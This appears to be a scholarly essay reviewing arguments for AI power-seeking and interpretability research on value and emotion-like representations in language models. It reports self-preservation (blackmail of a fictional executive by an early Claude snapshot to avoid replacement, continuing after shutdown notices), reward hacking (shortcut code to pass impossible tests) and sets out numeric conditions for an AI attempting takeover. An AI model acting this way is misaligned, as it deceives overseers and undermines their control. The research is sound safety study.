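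The proportion of possible goals that favour power-seeking is a poor guide to how likely a trained system is to seek power if training makes some goals much more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly accounts for this by excluding goals that don't fit the training, but it assumes that training doesn't favour any of the remaining goals in new situations. Thorstad, by contrast, expects systems trained on text about nearly every area of human life to generalise much better than an agent that has seen only CoinRun. How well they generalise is an empirical question that neither the theorem nor the example of the old lady settles.

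In his 2024 paper, Thorstad also distinguishes what a training process rewards from what the trained system tries to achieve, if it tries to achieve anything. For example, developers might reward a model for holding users' attention, and the model might earn high scores through complicated internal processes, none of which represents attention as a goal. So even a perfect theorem about the rewards used in training wouldn't show what motivates the trained system.

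### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that we should treat a superintelligence's desires as random. He represents the desires of his imaginary agent, Sia, by a function that assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. For any two actions, her random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. When she has more than two options, or a series of choices, he finds that her choices are biased towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, and give her more choices later.

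Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of four days, and can take today's prize or wait. If the four prizes are equally likely to be her favourite, there is a three in four chance that she waits on the first day, by the same arithmetic as in the shutdown example.

The bias towards keeping her desires has a similar source. Suppose Sia will later choose between an apple and a banana, and she can first change her desires so that she is certain to choose the banana. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever fruit she prefers. There are three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and gets the apple, keeps them and gets the banana, or changes them and gets the banana. If the values of these outcomes all come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three, because two of the three outcomes involve keeping them.

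These biases differ considerably from the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent can prefer more choices without even preferring survival. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six chance of death but offers the same choice again if she survives. Random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow also stresses that a bias can raise the probability of an action without making it likely.

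A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that most agents with random desires would gather technology and resources early, because these give more control later. Gallow agreed that more plans begin with actions that open up later choices, but replied that such plans may also leave more to chance. He said he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then argued that comparing one complete plan with another misses the point of instrumental convergence. Suppose an early action makes every later action ten times as effective. A given plan that starts with it may be no more likely to be preferred than one that doesn't, but the best plan may still nearly always start with it. This seems right, and Gallow's own bias towards more choices works in a similar way.

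Tarsney is more favourable to convergence. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and its goals as a ranking of final outcomes, with strengths of preference. Unlike the earlier theorems, this doesn't assume that the agent adds up a reward for every moment. He concludes that the idea that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may not help us predict much. If one option leads to A or B and another to C or D, neither gives more power in any sense that holds for most goals, and we can't predict the choice without knowing what the agent wants.

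We can predict more from instrumental convergence when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Suppose one option would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked without giving anything up. No other option could be better, whatever the agent wanted, so we could predict a good deal about its choice without knowing its goals. But Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he doubts the common argument that any sufficiently well-trained agent must do so.

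Gallow and Tarsney both start with an agent that already has desires or goals. Gallow raises the possibility that a machine could play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of them, but sets that possibility aside.

### Dangerous plans and the agents that choose them

Some people argue that the danger comes from difficult tasks themselves, because most plans that would achieve something very hard also involve gaining control over people or resources. If so, any system that succeeds is likely to be dangerous. This argument still assumes something about how the system chooses a plan, even though it seems to avoid assumptions about motivation.

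In the coffee robot example, the building's layout determines how likely each route is to succeed, and so how much chance of success the robot gives up by taking the direct route, but not which route it takes. Given the same available plans, a robot that considers only the chance of success takes the detour, while a robot with a large enough penalty for avoiding the switch takes the direct route.

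The view would still matter if nearly every plan that could succeed were dangerous, because then only a very selective system could succeed safely, and developers might not know how to build one. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their result doesn't apply to systems that aren't retargetable and isn't a concern for systems whose goals match human interests.

### When taking power would be worth it

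Carlsmith has since set out the conditions under which an AI would rationally try to take over the world. Some concern its ability to act as an agent. It must be able to make and evaluate plans, and its planning must drive its behavior in the particular case, since a system that can plan could still act without planning. It must behave consistently enough to carry out a plan, and the plans it considers must include taking over.

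Other conditions concern what the AI wants. It must be motivated at least partly to cause outcomes in the world, and it must care about a period long enough for it to take over and then use the power. Taking over wouldn't help an AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee if doing so would take a month.

The remaining conditions concern the AI's incentives, which depend on how good its best peaceful alternative is, how much better the world would be for it after a successful takeover, how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Suppose the AI values the peaceful alternative at 80, success at 100 and failure at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 80%. If it also objects to the necessary lying or violence enough to subtract 10 from the value of both success and failure, the chance must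 be above 90%. If, in addition, failure is worth −100 instead of 0 before that subtraction, the chance must be above 95%.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments avoid these calculations by assuming that a superintelligence could take over easily and in many different ways. The chance of success is then close to 100%, and the AI can find a method it doesn't object to. This fits Tarsney's conclusion that convergence is most predictive for agents that could gain near-absolute power. Modest objections can be enough to deter a weaker agent. If the peaceful alternative in the example were worth 95 and the objection still subtracted 10, the AI would not choose takeover even if success were certain.

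Several of these conditions sound like feelings, but Carlsmith's analysis treats them as weights in a decision, and in the example each one is a number. An AI may be satisfied with the alternative, ambitious for more, inhibited about lying or averse to failing. In people, such states usually involve affect, and guilt and fear probably prevent many crimes.

### Four kinds of agent

An agent can be intelligent and effective without meeting all these conditions. The table compares four designs that differ in how they relate to the future.

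| | What guides it | Reason to avoid shutdown | Reason to gather power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon outcome-ranker | The outcomes it expects, however distant | For most goals | When the benefits outweigh the costs |
| Short-horizon agent | Outcomes in the next few minutes, say | Only if shutdown would come before it achieves its goal | Only if the power pays off in time |
| Conduct-ranker | A ranking of its own present actions | Only if its ranking happens to favour an action that avoids it | Only if its ranking happens to favour it |
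| Prompted system | Whatever task it receives | Possibly, while it is doing the task | Possibly, if the task is long enough |

Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind an agent that ranks outcomes over a long horizon, and the theorems about optimal and trained agents describe versions of that agent.

A short horizon removes most of an agent's reason to seek power that would take years to become useful, but it does less to prevent the agent from resisting shutdown. The coffee robot's trip may last only three minutes, but the off switch is on the way, so even a robot with no goals beyond those three minutes has a reason to take the detour to avoid being shut down.

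For an agent that ranks only its own actions, the counting argument can give the opposite result. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions: moving up, down, left or right, and jumping. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless it moves down. An agent that ranks later outcomes will move down under most rankings, because it can reach many more outcomes by surviving. If the agent instead ranks the five actions themselves, ignoring their outcomes, it will move down only if that action comes first, as it does in one ranking in five, so most rankings lead to its death. Turner and Tadepalli regard such agents as less worrying but also less useful, since people usually want a machine to get something done.

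Preferences about conduct can be hard to separate from preferences about outcomes. An agent that ranks honest answers above dishonest ones will answer honestly now, even if that leads someone to switch it off. But an agent that wants to give as many honest answers as possible over its lifetime is promoting an outcome, and it can give more of them if it survives. Similarly, if an agent follows the rule of doing whatever a wise judge would approve of, and the judge would approve of ending a disease, the agent has a reason to end it, and power would help.

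The businessman with auto-activation deficit chose his bridge cards to win once someone else had got him started. A system that acts only when prompted may likewise rank outcomes while it carries out a request. Waiting for a prompt therefore limits when the instrumental convergence argument applies, but doesn't prevent it from applying.

Engineers can also supply the prompts automatically. Tarsney describes *language agents*, in which a person states an objective, a language model makes a plan, and a surrounding program carries out the plan and reports the results so that the model can revise the plan. The model might do nothing without prompts, but the system can pursue a goal as long as the program keeps running. In a language agent, a few lines of code can serve the same function as the drive that the businessman lacked, whether or not that drive is a form of affect.

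### Whether affect is part of the assumption

Arguments for convergent power-seeking assume an agent that represents outcomes, compares how much better some are than others, cares about a long enough future, and uses these comparisons to guide its plans. Affect may perform many of these functions in humans, as Carruthers thinks, but the arguments don't depend on what performs them, and in the coffee robot a short calculation is enough. Someone who believes that all choice requires feeling could deny that the robot really chooses, but the robot would still take the same detour.

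Adding affect wouldn't change power-seeking in a predictable way either. Fear of shutdown would give an agent another reason to avoid shutdown, for its own sake. Guilt about deceiving people, or contentment with the peaceful alternative, would give it reasons not to seek power. To predict what an agent with feelings would do, we would need to know what its feelings are about and how strong they are, just as we need to know the weights in an agent without feelings.

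Arguments for convergent power-seeking depend on the system having an internal ranking of outcomes that influences what it does. Nobody writes such a ranking into a language model, and training might produce a single consistent ranking, many local preferences that conflict, or only a habit of describing preferences when asked.

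## Whether language models have a value scale that drives their choices

Developers often train language models with rewards, but this doesn't imply that a trained model wants reward, or even that it compares its options by how much reward each would bring. Training uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and the model need never see the reward itself. Suppose raters consistently score short answers above long ones. Short answers become more common until the model hardly ever gives a long one. After release, the model still gives short answers even though nobody computes the scores.

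Training could have produced this result by teaching the model to represent short answers as better and to choose them for that reason. It could also have produced weights that link questions of this kind directly to short answers, with no estimate of value in between. The model would then resemble the animal in Hayden and Niv's example, whose learned tendencies show what it will do but not how it ranks the alternatives.

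To tell these possibilities apart, researchers study the model's activations, a list of thousands of numbers at each point in a text. A direction is a pattern across that list, and it can be strong, weak or reversed. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to predict something, such as the model's next choice, from the activations. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers can also remove a direction. Probing, steering and removal correspond roughly to brain imaging, stimulation and lesions. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and steering can push a model into states it wouldn't normally enter, so the best evidence for a value scale would combine all three methods.

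An experiment in *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) illustrates the gap between what training rewards and what a model represents. The researchers found a direction in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that tracks how likely the model's current attempt is to succeed. They then trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from a list, using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones without computing a reward score. After training, this success signal was strongest on the preferred word in 36% of trials, up from a near-chance 21% before training. But the signal rose only when the word appeared in the model's own answer. It didn't rise on the same word in the user's list, and strengthening the signal there didn't make the model pick that word more often. Training seems to have made the model more confident after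 choosing the word without making this signal the reason for the choice, which may have been some other signal.

### Which conversations models say they prefer

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues looked for a value scale in models' reports about conversations. As Williams describes the procedure, they placed two transcripts in a model's context as if it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it happier or less sad. They tested 56 models and used each model's answers to estimate a utility for every conversation and how much that utility varied. The answers were consistent enough for these utilities to predict them, and larger models were more consistent.

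The Center for AI Safety publishes average scores for common kinds of conversation. Positive personal reflection scores +2.30 and coding +0.70. Tedious tasks score −0.33, conversations with a user in crisis −1.34, and attempts to make the model break its rules −1.63.

These utilities summarise the models' answers and needn't correspond to anything inside the models. The researchers therefore trained probes on the activations of 12 open models. According to Williams, the probes predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as the fitted utilities (84.6%). The relevant information was in the activations before anyone asked for a comparison. But a probe might predict preferences from the topic of a conversation alone. The researchers also didn't steer the models along the directions they had found, so the information may have had no effect on the answers.

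They also gave models a tool for ending a conversation, which the models used more when the conversation's estimated utility was low, though this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams suggests that a model may have learned which requests are inappropriate, which might lead it both to end such conversations and to report that they made it sad. This explanation fits the low scores for rule-breaking, but it fits the scores for tedious work and users in crisis less well because neither is inappropriate. A model could still have learned from human writing that people find such conversations dull or upsetting.

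Another of their experiments comes closer to goal-directed choice. The researchers optimised images until a model strongly preferred them, then let models choose repeatedly among four doors, one of which led to such an image. The models came to favour that door. They had to learn what lay behind each door, as Dickinson and Balleine's rats learned what each lever delivered. The natural next step would be a devaluation test, in which the experimenters make the image less attractive. A model that had chosen the door for the sake of the image should then stop choosing it, without first having to open it again.

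### A maze with arbitrary rewards

Most training rewards go to answers that people already consider good. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, tried to avoid this by training small models to move through a text maze whose squares were marked by emojis with no obvious good or bad associations. Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, lists the rewards as +20 for one kind of square, −10 for another and −0.1 for each ordinary step.

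Han and colleagues then compared the model's activations when it reached each kind of square. This gave them one direction for reward and one for punishment, and the two were almost exact opposites. Outside the maze, steering the model towards the punishment direction made it refuse more requests, speak more negatively about itself and become less confident in its answers. On maths problems, it got stuck repeatedly interrupting and correcting itself. Steering towards the reward direction had the reverse effects.

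These effects also appeared in models that had never seen the maze, so the training had connected the maze's squares to an axis the model already represented. The effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with training on examples, which involves no reward, so learning which squares to reach may be enough to make the connection.

Africa's results fit this explanation. On the measure used, −1 means the two directions are exact opposites and 0 means they are unrelated. Two Qwen models that had learned the maze scored −0.54 and −0.86, while a Llama model that never mastered it scored +0.09. The comparison covers only three models, which also differ in other ways.

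Han and colleagues interpret the axis as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Such an estimate is useful, but it doesn't rank options. A coffee robot with only this estimate could tell that its trip was going badly, but not whether fetching tea would have been better. Williams points out that the researchers found no separate values for going north or south, and that they took their measurements as the model arrived at a square, when the choice was nearly over. The axis might still govern the simple decision of whether to carry on or try something else. Jiang and colleagues found that steering their success signal downwards made Qwen3-8B change course more often on competition maths problems, and steering it upwards made the model persist.

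Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested whether a model relies on a direction of this kind when it moves. In their maze, an unavoidable wind carried the model to a square worth either +15 or −15 points. Telling some models in advance where the wind would take them changed their behaviour. In Qwen3-4B, bad news altered about 41% of moves before the wind arrived, and good news about 24%. Steering the model along the good–bad direction by about as much as the news did altered only 3.8% of moves. Removing the direction hardly changed the difference between the model's behaviour after good news and after bad news.

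So the direction could influence the model's moves, but the news seems to have affected them mainly in some other way. The researchers then trained the model with Han and colleagues' maze rewards. After training, removing the direction at three points in the network reduced the difference by 19%, compared with 2% before. The training made the model depend more on this value-related direction, but most of its response to the news still didn't depend on it at the points tested.

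Li and colleagues also found that the signal depended on how the model had learned of the outcome. They fitted a direction to cases with a warning and applied it to cases without one. Even when the model had been told its score in both, the direction kept only 24% to 55% of its above-chance accuracy. A plain scale of outcomes should give 15 points the same value with or without a warning. Good and bad outcomes were also easier to tell apart after a warning. A signal of pleasure might depend on the warning, because people often enjoy a surprise more than something they expected, but we would then expect good and bad outcomes to be easier to tell apart without one.

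### Choosing between tasks

The strongest evidence for a value scale that drives choice comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers offered two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let the model choose which task in each pair to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. The researchers used the choices to estimate a utility for each task, then trained a probe to predict that utility from the model's activations as it finished reading the task.

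The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured utilities at .87 in Gemma and .94 in Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were .83 and .87. A similar probe using a separate program's representation of the text did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain the result.

The signal also changed when the model's preferences did. When a prompt told the model that it adored cheese, the model chose tasks about cheese more often, and the probe's score for those tasks rose to match (a correlation of about .95). This resembles a devaluation test, since the task stays the same while its worth changes. The test is easier than the one the rats faced, because the prompt states the new preference.

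To test whether the signal affects choice, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they reversed the steering. The steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and a random direction had no effect. Changing the represented value of a task changed what Gemma did, whereas Reber's patients kept collecting a food after lowering their rating of it.

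This evidence is less conclusive because the same method produced no comparable swing in the larger Qwen model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen may respond differently to steering because only some parts of its network process each word, or that larger models may keep different characters' preferences more separate. Either explanation could be right, but most of the systems people worry about are larger than Gemma, so a method that works only in Gemma provides little evidence about them.

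Williams also reports that removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged. Other directions may compensate for the missing one, since Gilg and colleagues found several independent directions that track preferences. Alternatively, steering may use a route that has little influence on ordinary choices. Removing all the preference-related directions at once would help to decide between these explanations, although it might also damage other abilities.

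### Applying Williams's criteria

A value scale needn't resemble pleasure. Williams divides the criteria for functional valence into thin ones, which many other states would also meet, and thick ones, which begin to distinguish valence from those states. The thin criteria describe the basic form of a valenced state and require it to respond predictably to circumstances without anyone asking about it.

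The thick criteria include having valence's familiar effects on action, thinking and the comparison of options. They also require the state to be the subject's own, as when someone is sad rather than thinking that a friend is sad. The table compares the three main studies against these criteria. Williams discusses only some of the entries for Gilg and colleagues.

| | Ren and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Gilg and colleagues |
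|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, graded, positive or negative state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictable, unprompted response | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seeks more or less of something | Some models end conversations they rate badly | Doubt and refusal fit only loosely | Chooses between tasks |
| Acts to change the state itself | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Common scale that drives choice | Scale fits reports, cause not tested | No separate values for options | Yes in Gemma, when steered |
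| Belongs to the subject | Not tested | Not tested | Changes with the character the model plays |
| Biases attention, memory or judgement | Not tested | Not tested | One result that resembles it |

The result in the last row concerns judgement. When Gilg and colleagues subtracted the direction from one passage in a harmless business request, Gemma raised imaginary ethical problems in 49% of trials, compared with 2% when they subtracted it from a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt. Because the effect stayed with the altered passage, it looks more like a low opinion of that passage than like a bad mood, which tends to make a person judge all sorts of things more harshly.

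Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, have since tested whether models act to change their own states. They had a model write about two zones with meaningless names. The model then processed the finished text again while they steered it in a positive or negative direction during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The words were the same in every condition, so only the stored results of the model's earlier processing could differ. In five of seven models, the choice shifted towards the zone paired with positive steering and away from the zone paired with negative steering.

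The effect was about as large when the text described another person's visit, and it carried over to the models' predictions of what a third person would choose. Berg and Kaiser therefore conclude that the models had stored something about the zone rather than a record of their own feelings. Stored information of this kind is closer to a judgement of value than to valence.

In another experiment, OLMo-2-32B was given tools for controlling the steering. It didn't tend to give itself positive steering, but it often removed negative steering, especially when the steering was stronger. It removed steering in random directions less often. This resembles taking a painkiller, and Williams proposes a test of this kind. However, the model wrote some text under the steering before deciding, so it could have noticed that its writing had gone wrong and removed the cause. Williams's version would prevent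 this by having the model decide before it writes anything. The model's tendency not to add positive steering also fits the explanation that it was fixing a fault better than the explanation that it pursues pleasant states in general.

In the same paper's tests on OLMo models, hidden steering had almost no influence on choice after pre-training and a small influence after training on example conversations. Most of the influence appeared during direct preference optimisation. Li and colleagues' maze training also increased a model's dependence on a value-related direction. It is plausible that pre-training gives models representations of good and bad, and that later training gives those representations more control over behaviour. If so, training can strengthen whichever represented values help the model earn reward, without copying the reward itself into the model.

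### Preferences, judgements and roles

Williams considers several other interpretations of these internal states. The states could be preferences, which move a system towards some options without being pleasant or unpleasant. They could be judgements, such as the belief that fraud is bad, or beliefs about how someone feels. Or the model could be playing a character who has feelings, as an actor does.

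Gilg and colleagues' direction fits the first possibility best, because it influences what Gemma chooses. But it also separates true statements from false ones, which suggests that it represents something broader than a preference between tasks. Raising it made Gemma comply with harmful requests 65% of the time, up from 0%. A general representation of "good" or "acceptable" might explain all these results, and it might be as much a judgement as a preference.

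The models' reports in Ren and colleagues' study are easier to explain as judgements or role-play. Williams notes that asking a model which experience made it happier assumes that it can be happy, so the question may prompt it to play a character who can. The probes don't solve this problem, because a model playing a character also needs to keep track of what the character feels.

A model's preferences depend on the persona it plays. Gilg and colleagues instructed Gemma to play several personas, including an evil one whose preferences correlated weakly and negatively with the assistant's (−.15). A probe trained only on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences to some extent (.24). On completed answers, the probe's scores reversed, with harmful answers scoring higher than harmless ones. Gemma seems to represent "good" in the same way across personas but apply it to different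 things. The researchers found no clear sign of an underlying set of preferences that stayed the same across all personas.

This could mean that the preferences are fictional, or that they are real but belong to the persona, a view Williams attributes to Beckmann and Butlin. Williams leans towards role-play, partly because a fairly small part of the model's activations seems to determine which persona it adopts, whereas human personality doesn't appear to depend on an explicit representation of who to be. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites some evidence against role-play. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a pain-related direction in 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. Berg and Kaiser add that it doesn't respond in this way to harm aimed at the user. This distinction is necessary for a state to belong to the model, but a good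 actor would also keep track of which character had been hurt.

If preferences belong to a persona, predicting a model's behaviour requires knowing how stable that persona is, because an assistant that seems safe may behave differently once a user or a long conversation has pushed the model into another one. But a persona that lasts for only one conversation has less reason to prepare for a distant future, unless its goals extend beyond that conversation.

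### Whether a language model has desires

Some philosophers argue that language models already have desires. Williams cites Goldstein and Lederman's 2026 interpretationist guide to what ChatGPT wants as an example of a growing willingness to take this idea seriously. Interpretationists hold, roughly, that a system has a desire if attributing that desire to it makes good sense of its behaviour. If someone keeps choosing coffee, pays more for it and looks for another café when the first is closed, then they want coffee, whatever is going on in their brain. On this view, the consistency that Ren and colleagues found is direct evidence of desire, especially since it increases in larger models.

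Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that leading theories of belief, desire and pleasure, combined with leading theories of wellbeing, suggest that language agents have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. Language agents suit this argument because their plans serve a standing objective, whereas a chatbot may only answer the latest message.

One objection is that the models' behaviour isn't consistent enough. Berg and Kaiser report that Mikaelson and colleagues found some graded preferences in models about matters that affect AI systems, but these preferences were often inconsistent with one another. Gilg and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues' warning that question format strongly affects what such studies measure. An interpretationist should take this seriously, because a desire that depends on how a question is worded explains very little. The way preferences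 vary with persona raises a similar problem, though an interpretationist could ascribe different desires to each persona.

Critics who tie desire to feeling would object that even perfectly consistent choices don't show that a model wants anything. On Smithies's theory, wanting something is a disposition to feel pleasure in imagining it, so showing that a model has a desire would also require evidence about feeling. As with Radioman, this objection bears more on morality than on what the model will do.

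Interpretationism has a different weakness in forecasting. A desire we ascribe to a model to explain its choices between essays and maths problems may not predict what it would do with access to its own servers. A persuasive account of the internal mechanism would be a better guide to new situations, if the mechanism still operates in them. Gilg and colleagues have found part of such a mechanism in one model, and its readings already change with the model's persona.

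### What the models rank, and how far ahead

In the tests so far, Gemma comes closest to what the ranking claim requires. It represents unlike tasks on a common scale, and changing a task's position on that scale changes what Gemma chooses. The other models show parts of this. No model has been shown to have functional valence, since the thick criteria are mostly untested and the best result, OLMo's removal of negative steering, has a simpler explanation. These experiments can't establish felt valence, because they don't measure whether any of these states is conscious.

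Arguments for convergent power-seeking need more than a ranking of this sort. Gilg and colleagues offered models a choice of tasks to do immediately. A model could prefer solving an equation to writing spam without caring what happens after either. It would then be a conduct-ranker and have no general reason to gather power. Ren and colleagues asked about conversations that were supposedly over, so their main results don't show that models act for the sake of later outcomes either. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier asked models about hypothetical states of the world, and Berg and Kaiser report that those preferences also became more coherent in larger models. But the models only stated these preferences and didn't have to do anything to bring the outcomes about.

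There is little evidence on how far into the future models' preferences extend. In Li and colleagues' maze, the gap between the good and bad signals widened as the wind approached in three of the four models that had no maze training. We would expect this if nearer outcomes counted for more, but the delay was only a few moves. After maze training, the signal in Qwen3-4B also predicted the number of points still to be won much more accurately, but this too covers a very short period because an episode lasted 15 moves.

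*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) tests the question more directly. Qwen3 was given pairs of answers, one favouring the short term and the other the long term. Adding a direction to the model's activations shifted its choices towards one or the other, on questions that were not used to find the direction. Qwen3 therefore represents how far into the future an option reaches, and that representation can affect what it picks. But just as a financial adviser can recommend a pension without wanting one, a model can choose the long-term answer without having long-term aims.

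A language agent may not need long-term preferences of its own to have a reason to stay in operation. If it has a month-long project and plans for the project's outcome, it has a reason to keep operating for that month, and it may also have a reason to acquire resources that would become useful before the project ends. Researchers could test whether a model reasons this way by offering it an action that is worthless now but useful later, then varying how long the task lasts and how much the outcome is worth. If the model took the action only when it would become useful in time, and stopped taking it when the outcome lost its value, that would be good evidence that a ranking of future outcomes was guiding its choices.

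## Whether emotion-like states drive self-preserving behaviour in language models

In tests since 2025, some language models have blackmailed fictional managers who planned to replace them, and others have kept working after a notice that they were about to be shut down. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent with almost any unfinished task has a reason to act like this. But the behaviour also resembles fear and what computers do in films. The explanation affects which situations are dangerous and what would make them safer.

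In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion-like states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether those states affect its behaviour. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Directions for 171 emotions

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion, 205,200 stories in all. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th word fragment, by which point the emotion should be clear. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a direction for what was distinctive about that emotion. Finally, they removed patterns that also varied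 among emotionally neutral texts.

The directions respond to what a text means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says how much Tylenol (paracetamol) they have taken and asks for advice, and only the number changes between prompts. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction becomes more active and the "calm" direction becomes less active.

The axis along which the 171 directions differ most accounts for 26% of their variation. An emotion's position on this axis correlates at .81 with human ratings of how pleasant it is, across the 45 emotions for which the researchers had ratings. A second axis correlates at .66 with arousal, or how intense an emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler program that had learned from the same stories might also place joy far from grief. The correlation with pleasantness shows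 that Claude has learned how people describe emotions, but not that the first axis motivates it.

To test for motivation, the researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, then gave each activity an Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Ratings correlated positively with activation of the "blissful" direction (.71) and negatively with activation of the "hostile" direction (−.74).

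The researchers then steered the model while it read about half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" direction raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to 77%, and a 303-point loss would lower it to about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the directions that best predicted Claude's preferences also tended to change them most (correlation of .85).

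Gilg and colleagues similarly found that steering changes which task Gemma picks. However, Gemma then did the task it chose, whereas Claude only said which activity it would prefer. The blackmail and programming tests show more about how emotion-like states affect action.

### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely uses blackmail.

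The "desperate" direction first became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet, so at that point it represented his desperation. Activation rose again as the model considered how few minutes it had left and decided on blackmail, and fell when the model went back to ordinary emails. Steering with "desperate" made blackmail more common, while "calm" made it less common.

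Williams points out that steering with "happy" and steering with "sad" both made blackmail less common. These emotions lie at opposite ends of the valence axis, so feeling bad, or something that works like it, can't by itself explain why steering with "desperate" pushed the model towards blackmail. The researchers steered only with particular emotions, never along the valence axis itself.

Arousal doesn't explain the results either. Nervousness is an agitated state, yet weakening the "nervous" direction made blackmail more common, as if the model had lost some of its hesitation. Considering what each emotion implies about a situation may be more useful. Desperate people think they have run out of ordinary options, while nervous people notice what could go wrong. The directions may carry this kind of information, so steering could change how the model assesses its situation, with or without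 inducing something like a feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" direction makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, which fits this interpretation.

A moderate amount of "angry" steering also increased blackmail. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair, losing its only leverage over the executive. This would be a poor choice for an agent trying to avoid replacement. An emotion-like state can therefore disrupt goal-directed choice as well as strengthen it.

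The same directions affect behaviour unrelated to survival. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude first wrote a correct program that was too slow, then a shortcut that worked only for lists with a property that all the test lists shared. The "desperate" direction was weak during the first attempt, grew stronger with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and weakened once the shortcut had passed the tests. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating and adding the "calm" direction reduced it.

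Weakening "calm" also increased cheating and led to outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes remained composed and methodical. A calm tone is therefore poor evidence that no emotion-like state is affecting a model.

These experiments show that such states can influence a choice, but not that the model needs them to choose. To test that, researchers would have to remove the relevant directions and check whether the model could still compare its options, much as they silenced parts of the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys. If Claude, without those directions, still blackmailed the executive when the plan seemed likely to work and not otherwise, that would count against the functional-valence claim.

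### Whose emotions they are

Claude uses the same directions for its own apparent emotions, the user's and those of fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of representations for the current speaker and another for the other party, but neither set is specific to the assistant. According to Williams, the directions active when Claude responds sadly to a user are also active when a user asks it to play a sad character.

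This makes it harder to argue that the states belong to the model as a person's sadness belongs to them. That remains possible, because human brains probably also use some of the same mechanisms to feel an emotion and to recognise it in others, and some other part of the model might mark certain emotions as its own. But the results are what we would expect if the directions represent beliefs about how someone feels, including the character the model is playing.

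The directions are also local, meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming passage. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, they represent the child's fear, and may return to representing Claude's own apparent emotion when the story ends. The researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that works like a mood.

A model can still carry emotional information forward, because it can use its activations from earlier in the text. In one example, a user says their marriage has been going really well in one version of a message and really badly in the other, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Just before Claude replies, the "happy" direction is considerably more active in the version where the marriage has been going well.

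For agents that work for hours, it matters whether these states persist. A lasting desperate mood could affect every decision for the rest of a task, whereas a local state would need repeated triggers in the text. A difficult task might supply many of these, such as recurring error messages. Anthropic observed the "desperate" direction becoming active late in a programming session, when Claude detected that it was using up its remaining context window.

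### Replications in open models

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) also found a similar valence axis in models whose weights are public, using nine stories for each of the 171 emotions (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*). The main axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at up to .76 in Apertus-8B and .83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In Gemma the axis is clearest fairly early in the network and then fades, while in Apertus it appears only about halfway through. The arousal axis was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories.

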